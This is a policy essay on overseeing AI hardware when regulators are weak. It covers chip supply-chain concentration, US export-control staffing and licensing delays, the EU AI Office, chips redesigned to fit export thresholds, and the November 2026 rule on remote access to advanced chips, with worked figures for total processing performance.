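# Governing AI chips and data centres when regulators are weak and firms resist

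## AI infrastructure and what a regulator needs in order to oversee it

AI infrastructure consists of the specialised chips used for artificial intelligence, the factories and tools that make them, the data centres that house them, the power that runs them, and the cloud services through which people use them. It supplies compute, the processing power that developers need to train an AI system (build it by repeated calculation over large amounts of data) and then run it. The most capable systems take a great deal of compute to build, so governments have begun to oversee AI through its hardware. They license chip exports, require reports from developers who use very large amounts of compute, and decide who may build a data centre.

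AI chip and data centre firms usually know more about their industry than the officials who regulate them, and they can afford to fight rules they dislike. In many countries, the courts and ministries those officials rely on are unreliable. Some policy instruments work better than others under these conditions, depending largely on which part of the industry they apply to.

### One chip, from design to use

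Nvidia designs the B300, a recent chip for data centres, but contracts out its manufacturing, a strategy it calls "fabless". By the count of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and chips from Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Epoch AI attributes the large majority of the total to these three designers together with AMD and China's Huawei.

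The design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes most advanced AI chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Counterpoint Research put it at 75% in the third quarter, followed by Samsung at about 6.4% and China's SMIC at about 5% (Lahiri, *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*). These figures cover contract-made chips of every kind, so they probably understate TSMC's share of capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre processes used to make the best AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at the vast majority of the world total. To make advanced chips, TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands,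 produces (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

A processor also needs fast memory beside it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. TSMC then joins memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step known as advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80–85% of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging, and that they consumed nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. Yet they used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers, because phones and personal computers need those too. A regulator who wants to affect AI and little else would do better to focus on memory and packaging than on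 wafers.

Contract manufacturers build the finished chips into servers. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among its assemblers in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). By its own figure, Foxconn has reached its goal of a 40% share of the world's AI servers, and its chairman, Young Liu, says it aims for 45% as early as 2027, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World's A.I. Servers* (2026).

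The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports, citing the company's filing, that one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 and another for 14%. Some of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers and distributors, so an official who read only its sales records might lose track of a B300 chip one or two owners before it reached a data centre.

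An AI chip's final owner is probably one of five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. They use some of it themselves, and the cloud companies among them rent computing time to customers. At this point the supply chain widens to include many users. The world's stock of AI compute equals about 20 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of measure), and the leading AI developers do not yet use most of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Thousands of other businesses build on Nvidia's hardware, many through a cloud account.

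### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and the AI developer OpenAI, make the case for governing AI through this chain. They argue that compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI lack: governments can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it, and very few firms produce it.

Regulators can detect large AI systems because the systems need large buildings. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. Eight of these chips fit in one machine that draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs 2,500 machines and about 25.5 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. An operator can hardly acquire that much power, or the permits for it, without leaving traces. Finding out what a data centre is used for is harder, because most large ones hold general-purpose machines and nobody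 can tell from outside which model is running on them. To learn that, the regulator needs the operator's records.

AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by cutting off its network connection or power. A chip running one user's work also can't run another's at the same time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy a published method. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

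Measurement is straightforward by comparison. Officials can count chips and read their speed and memory from the specifications, whereas nobody has a good way to count talent. (Whether the amount of compute tells a regulator much about danger is a separate dispute.)

The concentration of supply strengthens the other three properties, because a government can gather information and apply rules at a handful of firms. New competitors also arrive slowly, because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period of concentrated manufacturing is ending. Recent market figures do not show this yet. TSMC's share in Counterpoint's data rose from 72% to 75% in a year, and the five largest owners of compute have increased their share too. The forecast could still be right, but these figures give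 governments no reason to treat the opportunity as already lost.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data, algorithms and talent on the four properties. Compute scored "high" on all four, and no other input scored "high" on any. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and some of them worked for a company that policies on compute would affect. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, who summarise the paper in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, call suspicion on this point "healthy". They also warn that control over so much compute could invite regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

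I think that worry reaches further than they take it.

Because AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few firms, a regulator needs fewer staff to oversee it. But concentration also makes each firm better able to resist regulation, since these firms are rich and hard to replace, and governments want their products.

### Four tasks and three weaknesses

The four properties describe the hardware, but oversight also needs regulatory capacity, which is a public body's ability to know what firms do, decide on rules, detect breaches and punish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, needs all four abilities. It must know which chips exist and who buys them, and decide which ones need an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item abroad. It must also detect when a buyer in a third country sends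 the chips on to a country barred from receiving them, and then impose a substantial penalty. Failure at any of these tasks wastes much of the work on the others, because a court cannot fine a firm for a breach that nobody noticed.

Sastry and colleagues use three broader categories: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Separating detection from punishment is useful here because a regulator can be good at one and very bad at the other.

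A regulator called "weak" may have any of three problems, and people often don't say which they mean. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a contest of power between states and technology companies from a shortage of technical capacity within the state. The third problem is general institutional weakness, and each of the three does the most damage in a different place.

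Firm resistance covers anything firms do to avoid, weaken, delay or reverse oversight, from lobbying and lawsuits to redesigning products or moving abroad. It most affects a regulator's ability to decide what to restrict. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier US export rules for China, so officials had no violation to detect or punish. In April 2025 the government had to decide again, and required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its speed of connection to other chips. The officials who wrote the earlier rules may have understood chips well, but the rules lost much of their force once a product existed that complied with them.

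Weak public institutions can undermine a capable regulator when courts take years, budgets do not arrive, or superiors set its decisions aside. Its ability to punish violations suffers most. For example, two capable engineers at a ministry might prove that a data centre has broken the terms of its permit, but if the case then sits in court for eight years, the operator pays nothing in that time. According to Engin and colleagues, states in the Global South often face a compound problem, in which they have formal authority over systems that depend on infrastructure they do not control, and their opponents have far greater legal and technical resources.

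Even in a rich state, political superiors can overrule a skilled agency. In January 2025 the US government published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences worldwide for Nvidia's data-centre chips and sorted countries into three tiers. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule. More engineering skill at the agency would not have prevented this. The reversal does not prove that institutions are weak or that lobbyists won, because an elected government may drop its predecessor's policy.

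### Formal compliance and the ability to govern

A regulator that lacks technical expertise is less able to know what firms are doing and to detect violations, and this weakness can go unnoticed for years because the paperwork is in order. An agency may have secure funding, full legal powers and no political interference, and still not understand what firms send it.

Engin and colleagues use an example from banking to illustrate the difference between formal compliance, where a firm does what the rule asks, and the ability to govern, where the regulator can check the result, dispute it and act on what it finds. Basel II, an international framework for the capital that banks hold against losses, required internationally active banks to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance. Regulators lacked the technical capacity to assess whether those models did what the banks claimed,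 so banks could comply in full while regulators remained unable to judge the risk. The consequences became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008, though Engin and colleagues do not measure how much of the crisis this explains. Longer disclosures would have helped little, because regulators could not evaluate the ones they had.

Ansari finds a similar gap in AI policy. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers and cloud companies to report above set thresholds. Britain relies on voluntary testing. According to Ansari, all three approaches depend on compute figures that firms report themselves, and none of the three governments has set up an independent technical way to verify them. A developer could split its training across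 several providers and still file a return that looks complete. Export controls have the same weakness because they depend on officials knowing who uses a chip after the sale but provide no way to find out.

### Questions to put to every instrument

A government in this position can try to make its regulator more capable or choose instruments that require less skill from it. Either way, four questions help to sort the options.

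The expertise a regulator needs depends on what it oversees. An honest inspector with a ledger can count the chips that leave a factory, but judging whether a particular job in a data centre is training a dangerous system requires specialists whom the AI companies also want to hire.

The number of staff a regulator needs depends less on the number of chips than on the number of separate judgements its officials must make. A small office could oversee one leading foundry and three memory makers, but it could not enforce a rule that requires officials to assess every large cloud customer.

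Cloud companies already record chip types and hours of use for billing, as Ansari notes, so requiring them to report this data would take little new equipment. The regulator would, however, depend on the cooperation of companies that earn money from the customers they report on.

A regulator with few experts will wrongly refuse some licences and wrongly approve some shipments. Officials will hear about a wrong refusal quickly, because companies have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 decision. Officials can also reverse a refusal, as the US government partly did in August 2025 when it licensed some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers. If they wrongly approve a shipment, perhaps nobody complains, and the power to switch the chips off passes to whoever now holds them. It therefore matters a good deal whether an instrument lets the regulator notice and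 correct both kinds of mistake.

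## The case for building a stronger public regulator first

The most direct answer to a weak regulator is to strengthen it before relying on anything else. Supporters of this view argue that other instruments still depend on capable public staff. If chips report their location, somebody has to decide which reports look suspicious and send an officer to check. If cloud companies report their largest customers, somebody has to notice who is missing from the reports. Private auditors need a licensing body that can tell a good audit from a bad one, and a condition in a building permit does little until an inspector visits. Similarly, the risk models that banks disclosed under Basel II were useful only to people who could understand them.

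The order also matters because an agency that doesn't understand chips has to let firms supply the technical parts of any instrument it adopts, and the firms then design products to exploit the gaps. Expertise takes years to build, so a government that adopts a workaround now and plans to hire later will run it without experts while firms are testing it.

BIS, the US export-control bureau, is a good test case for this view because much AI hardware policy depends on it and both auditors and the bureau have published a lot about its shortages.

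### What BIS has to work with

*Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024. More than half of the new posts (104 of 182) went to a new office that works to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of American networks and vehicles. The unit that handles export licences went from 217 posts to 218, while the number of applications it processed rose 53% between 2013 and 2023.

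BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials couldn't confirm what had become of the plan because the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS now plans one year at a time, which officials attribute to volatile funding. In March 2024 the bureau produced a new assessment that called for more staff, but it did not give GAO the model behind its numbers. Advocates of a larger BIS therefore lack a reliable estimate of how many people the job needs.

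The table combines GAO's counts with later figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 and from testimony by the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence.

| | 2013 | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement posts | 171 | 247 | 299 |
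| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | about 30,500 |
| Checks on foreign buyers and users | 1,033 | 1,509 | 1,840 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | 142 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* lists the average caseload of an enforcement agent as 26 on one page and 23 on another. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handle 6 to 10 cases. Each case also takes engineers' time. An investigator who wants a warrant over a shipment of servers needs an engineer to establish that the rules cover the chips inside, and perhaps to testify about it later. BIS had 33 technical staff doing this for about 150 investigators.

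Officers at American embassies and consulates carry out about 88% of the checks on foreign buyers. BIS had twelve of these officers in 2025, so each made about 135 checks that year, or more than one every two working days. Only 54 of the year's 1,840 checks took place before the goods left, which gives little protection against wrong approvals.

Published counts of BIS officers abroad differ. BIS listed 12 in its 2026 budget request, in ten cities including Beijing, Dubai and Singapore, and asked for 18 more. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress in July that the bureau wanted to go from 25 to 65. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in November *The Atlantic* put the number of agents overseas at about a dozen. The budget figures are consistent if 12 is the number of officers at work in 2025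 and 25 is the number of posts that the larger 2026 budget pays for. If so, about half of those posts were still empty in November.

### Slower licences and fewer people

The bureau reports that an average licence took 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came before the bureau's current leaders took office. Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless blamed them for it, comparing 2025 with 2023 in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

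The official average also makes BIS look faster than it is. It covers only applications that the bureau has finished processing, so one that has been pending for a year isn't counted. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), companies described applications pending for one to two years, and only 30% thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. The council represents exporters, who have an interest in complaining, but CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by a Washington research institute, also found waits far above the official average. Its sample leaned towards semiconductor exports, so it is more informative about AI chips than about licences in general.

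Some of the trouble comes from staff leaving. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026, cites federal personnel data showing that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024. The licensing unit had lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Nine of the senior officials who left the unit had worked at BIS for at least ten years, under administrations of both parties. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left the bureau were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The same person attributed the fall in licences processed partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications.

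Congress has increased BIS's budget, though by less than the bureau wanted. For fiscal 2026 BIS asked for $303 million, and according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* it got $235 million, up from $191 million in 2024. For 2027 it has asked for $450 million and a total of 1,077 positions, about 630 of which already exist. The 448 new posts would be 370 in enforcement, 38 for engineers and 40 for tariff investigations, according to Kessler's testimony and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026).

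Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to grant the whole increase. In May, the House committee in charge of spending voted 32 to 28 to approve a bill with the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026)). Its Senate counterpart proposed $414.2 million in November (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Neither bill is law. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a stopgap law keeps spending near 2026 levels until 11 December. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that another stopgap is the most likely outcome, perhaps until February or March.

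BIS still has roughly its 2026 budget, but its workload keeps growing. Since 19 November it has had to license advanced chips for any data centre, in any country, that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### What more inspectors can achieve

Most of the money in BIS's 2027 budget request would pay for enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that the request includes no plan for the licence backlog. A field experiment in India gives some idea of what a regulator gains by simply inspecting more.

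Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From a sample of 960 plants, they randomly assigned some to a group whose inspection rate was roughly doubled, while the regulator treated the others as before. The researchers required the regulator to assign the additional inspections at random, so inspectors had no choice over them.

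Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves, so Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing where to go. They estimated that when the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. An inspection the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as a random one. But the regulator still had poor information about which plants were polluting, and the model implied that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

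This supports the case for expertise much more than the case for headcount. The Gujarat inspectors had useful knowledge about where to look, and the reform wasted it by choosing plants at random. The experiment doesn't show that extra visits would have achieved as little if the inspectors had chosen the plants, although they would presumably have started with the worst ones and found less with each further round. Unlike factories, smuggled servers move, so good information about where to look is probably worth even more to BIS than it was in Gujarat.

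BIS doesn't share some of its information well with the other departments that review licence applications. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few staff at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can open. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to trigger the dispute procedure, which would get them the full information. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to start modernising its computer systems. Its 2027 request for new agents and overseas officers is for $151.9 million. If the Gujarat result carries over at all, the computer systems should come before the new staff.

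### Europe's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has a harder job than BIS and fewer people to do it. The Commission created the office in 2024 to oversee the most general AI models under the EU's AI Act, and said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. They include lawyers, economists and technology specialists, and some promote AI research and adoption rather than work on enforcement.

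The office's legal powers are strong. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how well the office uses these powers.

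BIS can often settle a case by establishing which chip was shipped and who received it. The AI Office has to judge whether a developer has properly assessed and reduced a model's risks, which takes scarcer skills, though it's helped by having far fewer firms to watch than BIS does. The office also draws on outside expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to risks. Contractors can run the tests, but officials still need to know which tests to order and when to doubt the results.

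### Ways to pay for and find experts

Funding a regulator through fees would free it from the yearly uncertainty about its budget that BIS officials complain about. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority covers its costs by charging the firms it regulates. In the United States, Congress would first have to change the law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from charging to consider a licence application.

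The usual worry about industry funding is capture, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how it might happen. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency to review new medicines, and in return it has accepted target dates for decisions. Reviews became faster, but Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA disputed their analysis. The danger seems to come from exchanging fees for faster decisions, so a legislature could reduce it by fixing a levy in law that stays the same whether the regulator approves, refuses or decides late. A tax on chips or computing could also provide the money.

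Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made a different financial argument, telling Congress that enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year. That may be true on average, but a few very large cases account for most of the total. A regulator funded by fines would also have a reason to pursue firms that can pay instead of the shell companies that moved the chips.

Higher pay is the obvious way to compete for engineers. American financial regulators can already pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. No government will match the leading AI companies' pay, but it may not need to, because a regulator needs dozens of specialists rather than the thousands a company needs, and some people will accept less money for public work. But higher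 pay won't keep staff who leave because their superiors ignore them, as Bloomberg's account suggests many at BIS did.

A regulator can get current knowledge more quickly by borrowing a specialist on secondment for a year or two than by recruiting one. But a specialist who may go back to a firm that the regulator oversees will probably have that in mind while deciding that firm's case. A 1970 US law partly addresses this by letting federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and non-profit bodies but not from ordinary companies. However, this restriction excludes some knowledge of the newest chips, which exists only inside the companies that make them.

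Several regulators can also share one group of experts. Five small Caribbean states have done this for telecommunications since 2000. A joint authority gives technical advice, and each country's own regulator issues the licences. This may be the only realistic way for a country that could never employ ten chip engineers to have any. Such bodies are slow to set up because governments must agree on who pays and who leads. They also leave punishment to the national regulator, so they can't help a country whose courts don't work.

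### Learning by owning the machines

Publicly owned computing would give a state first-hand knowledge of how large clusters work. Engineers who run one learn what a training run looks like in the records of power use and network traffic, and how easily a user could disguise it. When a cloud company objects that a reporting duty is technically impossible, the engineers can test the claim on their own machines. They also learn what computing costs, which helps officials judge whether a rule would really ruin a company.

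Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia processors. That is about 0.03% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute, so public machines are unlikely to weaken the big owners' market position. But a few thousand processors are probably enough to learn how such systems behave.

A large government-owned machine is expensive and takes years to build, chips age fast, and the supplier is usually Nvidia, one of the companies under supervision. Renting time from a cloud company would be quicker, but the company would keep the operating records and the experience of running the hardware, which the regulator wants to learn from. In practice, universities and research agencies tend to run public supercomputers, so the knowledge will stay with their scientists unless the regulator has a guaranteed share of the machine and sends its own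 staff to work there.

### When leaders overrule their experts

Money and recruitment do not protect experts from their own superiors, and the recent history of BIS makes this the most serious objection to building capacity first. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors rarely did. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former official says that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that directors did nothing about it. According to RedState, *The Atlantic* found that Commerce had moved BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, typically three or four at a time. The department said the assignments were temporary and cited serious threats against Lutnick.

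Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, and the administration gives a different account. The White House says it has ended the rubber-stamping of licences. BIS reports that it granted 16 licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the previous administration. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The refusals did tighten controls, and they needed no extra staff. The fines are weaker evidence of capacity, because a single settlement with Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, supplied $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Some of the critics' evidence is public. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, shows that BIS added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year after 9 October 2025.

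Supporters of a stronger regulator can reply that the same leaders would control any other instrument. A location check built into a chip is no use if the person who receives the alert is not allowed to act on it. Congress can try to limit this by requiring the agency to publish its decisions and meet deadlines, but that works imperfectly. Warren had to write to BIS to ask for the 2024 annual report that the law already required. Outside investigators can do more, and Commerce's inspector general began to examine the bureau's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November 2026. But investigators can establish that leaders ignored a warning only if competent staff gave it and recorded it.

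## The case for licensing a few suppliers under simple rules

A government that cannot hire enough experts, or whose leaders ignore the ones it has, could choose rules that take less expertise to apply. Supporters of this approach want a small agency to concentrate on the few companies that make AI chips and chipmaking tools. Its officials would decide most cases by checking specification sheets against numerical limits, and would not try to judge what thousands of cloud customers are doing.

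A numerical limit sets in advance which chips need an export licence, so nobody has to predict how each buyer will use them. Where a numerical limit isn't enough, the agency can rely on a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as true unless the firm proves otherwise. If the law presumes that an advanced chip is meant for a data centre, the manufacturer has to show that it isn't. The shipment waits in the meantime, so delay hurts the firm more than the agency.

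Simple limits also give a well-funded company less to dispute. Its lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI model is dangerous, but they can hardly contest how many operations a chip performs per second when the company advertises the figure.

### The evidence from banking

The best-known defence of simple rules is a paper on bank regulation, *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and Madouros pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the disc stays roughly constant. They thought bank regulators had gone wrong by relying on complex calculations instead of simple rules. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long and used five risk weights, so an official could work out a bank's capital ratio with pen and paper.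 Basel II was 347 pages long and let banks calculate their risks with their own models.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, give a statistical reason why a cruder rule can sometimes predict better. They divide the error in a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A method's bias is how far its average answer lies from the truth, and its variance is how much its answers change from one sample of data to another. A simple rule has more bias because it ignores information, but less variance because it estimates few or no quantities from the data. When there are few past cases to learn from, the lower variance can outweigh the added bias. Regulators have even fewer AI disasters than banking crises to study, so this part of the argument probably applies well to AI.

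Haldane tested the idea on bank failures. According to the Bank of England (2012), simple measures such as the leverage ratio (a bank's capital divided by its total assets) predicted failure better than measures that weight assets by risk. But several studies of American banks have found no clear advantage for the leverage ratio, and a later test by Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) complicates the conclusion.

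Buckmann and colleagues studied the 2006 accounts of 76 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets. They set a minimum for each ratio, then counted how many of the banks below it failed in the financial crisis and how many survived. The leverage ratio was the best single predictor. The risk-weighted ratio, which regulators had relied on before the crisis, was the worst. The order was reversed in North America, where regulators had also enforced a leverage ratio. This fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, although regional differences in risk could also explain it.

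The leverage ratio may have worked partly because most banks had no reason to manipulate it. Chip designers have been working around American limits since 2022, so regulating chips by a single number may work less well. Buckmann and colleagues offer a partial remedy. When a regulator wanted to catch nearly all the failures, three ratios together did better than any one of them, and each limit could be looser. To identify 85% of the failed banks, a regulator using leverage alone had to set the minimum at 5%, but one who also used the other two ratios could set it at 4.15%.

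Haldane and Madouros accepted that a simple rule depends heavily on the judgement and experience of whoever picks it. Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that Haldane called for simpler rules and lighter oversight in exchange for structural reform of the banks, although *The Wall Street Journal* had taken the speech to mean that no more examiners were necessary.

### Chips built to fit the limits

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if its computing speed exceeded a set threshold and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly.

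A revision in October 2023 aimed to close such loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes. BIS replaced the test of connection speed with measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance per square millimetre of chip. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, according to a copy of the official note published by GOMSA (2026).

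Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the new limits of 2,400. That was only about 15% of the H100's TPP, which made the H20 much worse for training large models. But it could read its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3.35, and memory speed often determines how quickly a trained model can answer its users. BIS took a year and a half to add memory speed to its tests, which it did with the H20 decision of April 2025. It now uses several measures, much as Buckmann and colleagues would recommend, but it added them in response to gaps in its earlier tests.

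By then BIS had also tried a much more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which favoured 18 countries and set quotas for a second tier that included most others. A customer could receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers produced by training. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025), the bureau cited the burden on industry, the offence to second-tier countries and the harm to American innovation.

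BIS left the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule on the books for another eighteen months. In 2023 BIS had said that Chinese companies might rent the computing power they were not allowed to buy. The rule would have restricted such rentals, and Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* observed that withdrawing it appeared to reopen the gap. The pause also caused confusion about older rules. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance, summarised by National Law Review (2026), that selling the chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent had required a licence since 2023, wherever those companies received them.

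Officials can also move a limit to suit a product. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to consider licences for China case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just 0.4% under the limit. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) named the MI325X and Nvidia's H200 as chips that could now qualify. Among other conditions, an outside laboratory must test every shipment, and sales to China are capped at half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The government probably set the limits this close to existing products more to allow their sale than to mark the point at which chips become dangerous.

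### The November 2026 rule

BIS addressed the rental gap on 19 November 2026 with the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. The text is 132 pages long, but an example can explain its main provision.

A supplier that wants to sell Nvidia servers to a data centre in Japan, for example, needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS adds up the TPP of sites that work as a single system, so the operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster among several buildings.

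A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company's Tokyo subsidiary is therefore restricted. The limit also covers computing that a Japanese customer rents to train AI models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one.

In export law, a supplier also "knows" of a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of one. BIS now expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve that doubt before shipping, so it gains nothing by avoiding awkward questions.

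These duties continue after delivery. If the Japanese operator later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, it needs a licence itself, even if somebody else imported the chips. An operator that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips.

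Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the preamble seems to require a licence for the same systems after 90 days, and advises companies to check before relying on the exemption.

### How much computing 12 million TPP is

An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre therefore exceeds the limit of 12,000,000 with its 758th chip (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). Nvidia also advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second, which would halve the number of chips, but that speed assumes the chip can skip half the calculations, and BIS does not count speeds reached this way.

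National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the same sum for newer hardware:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

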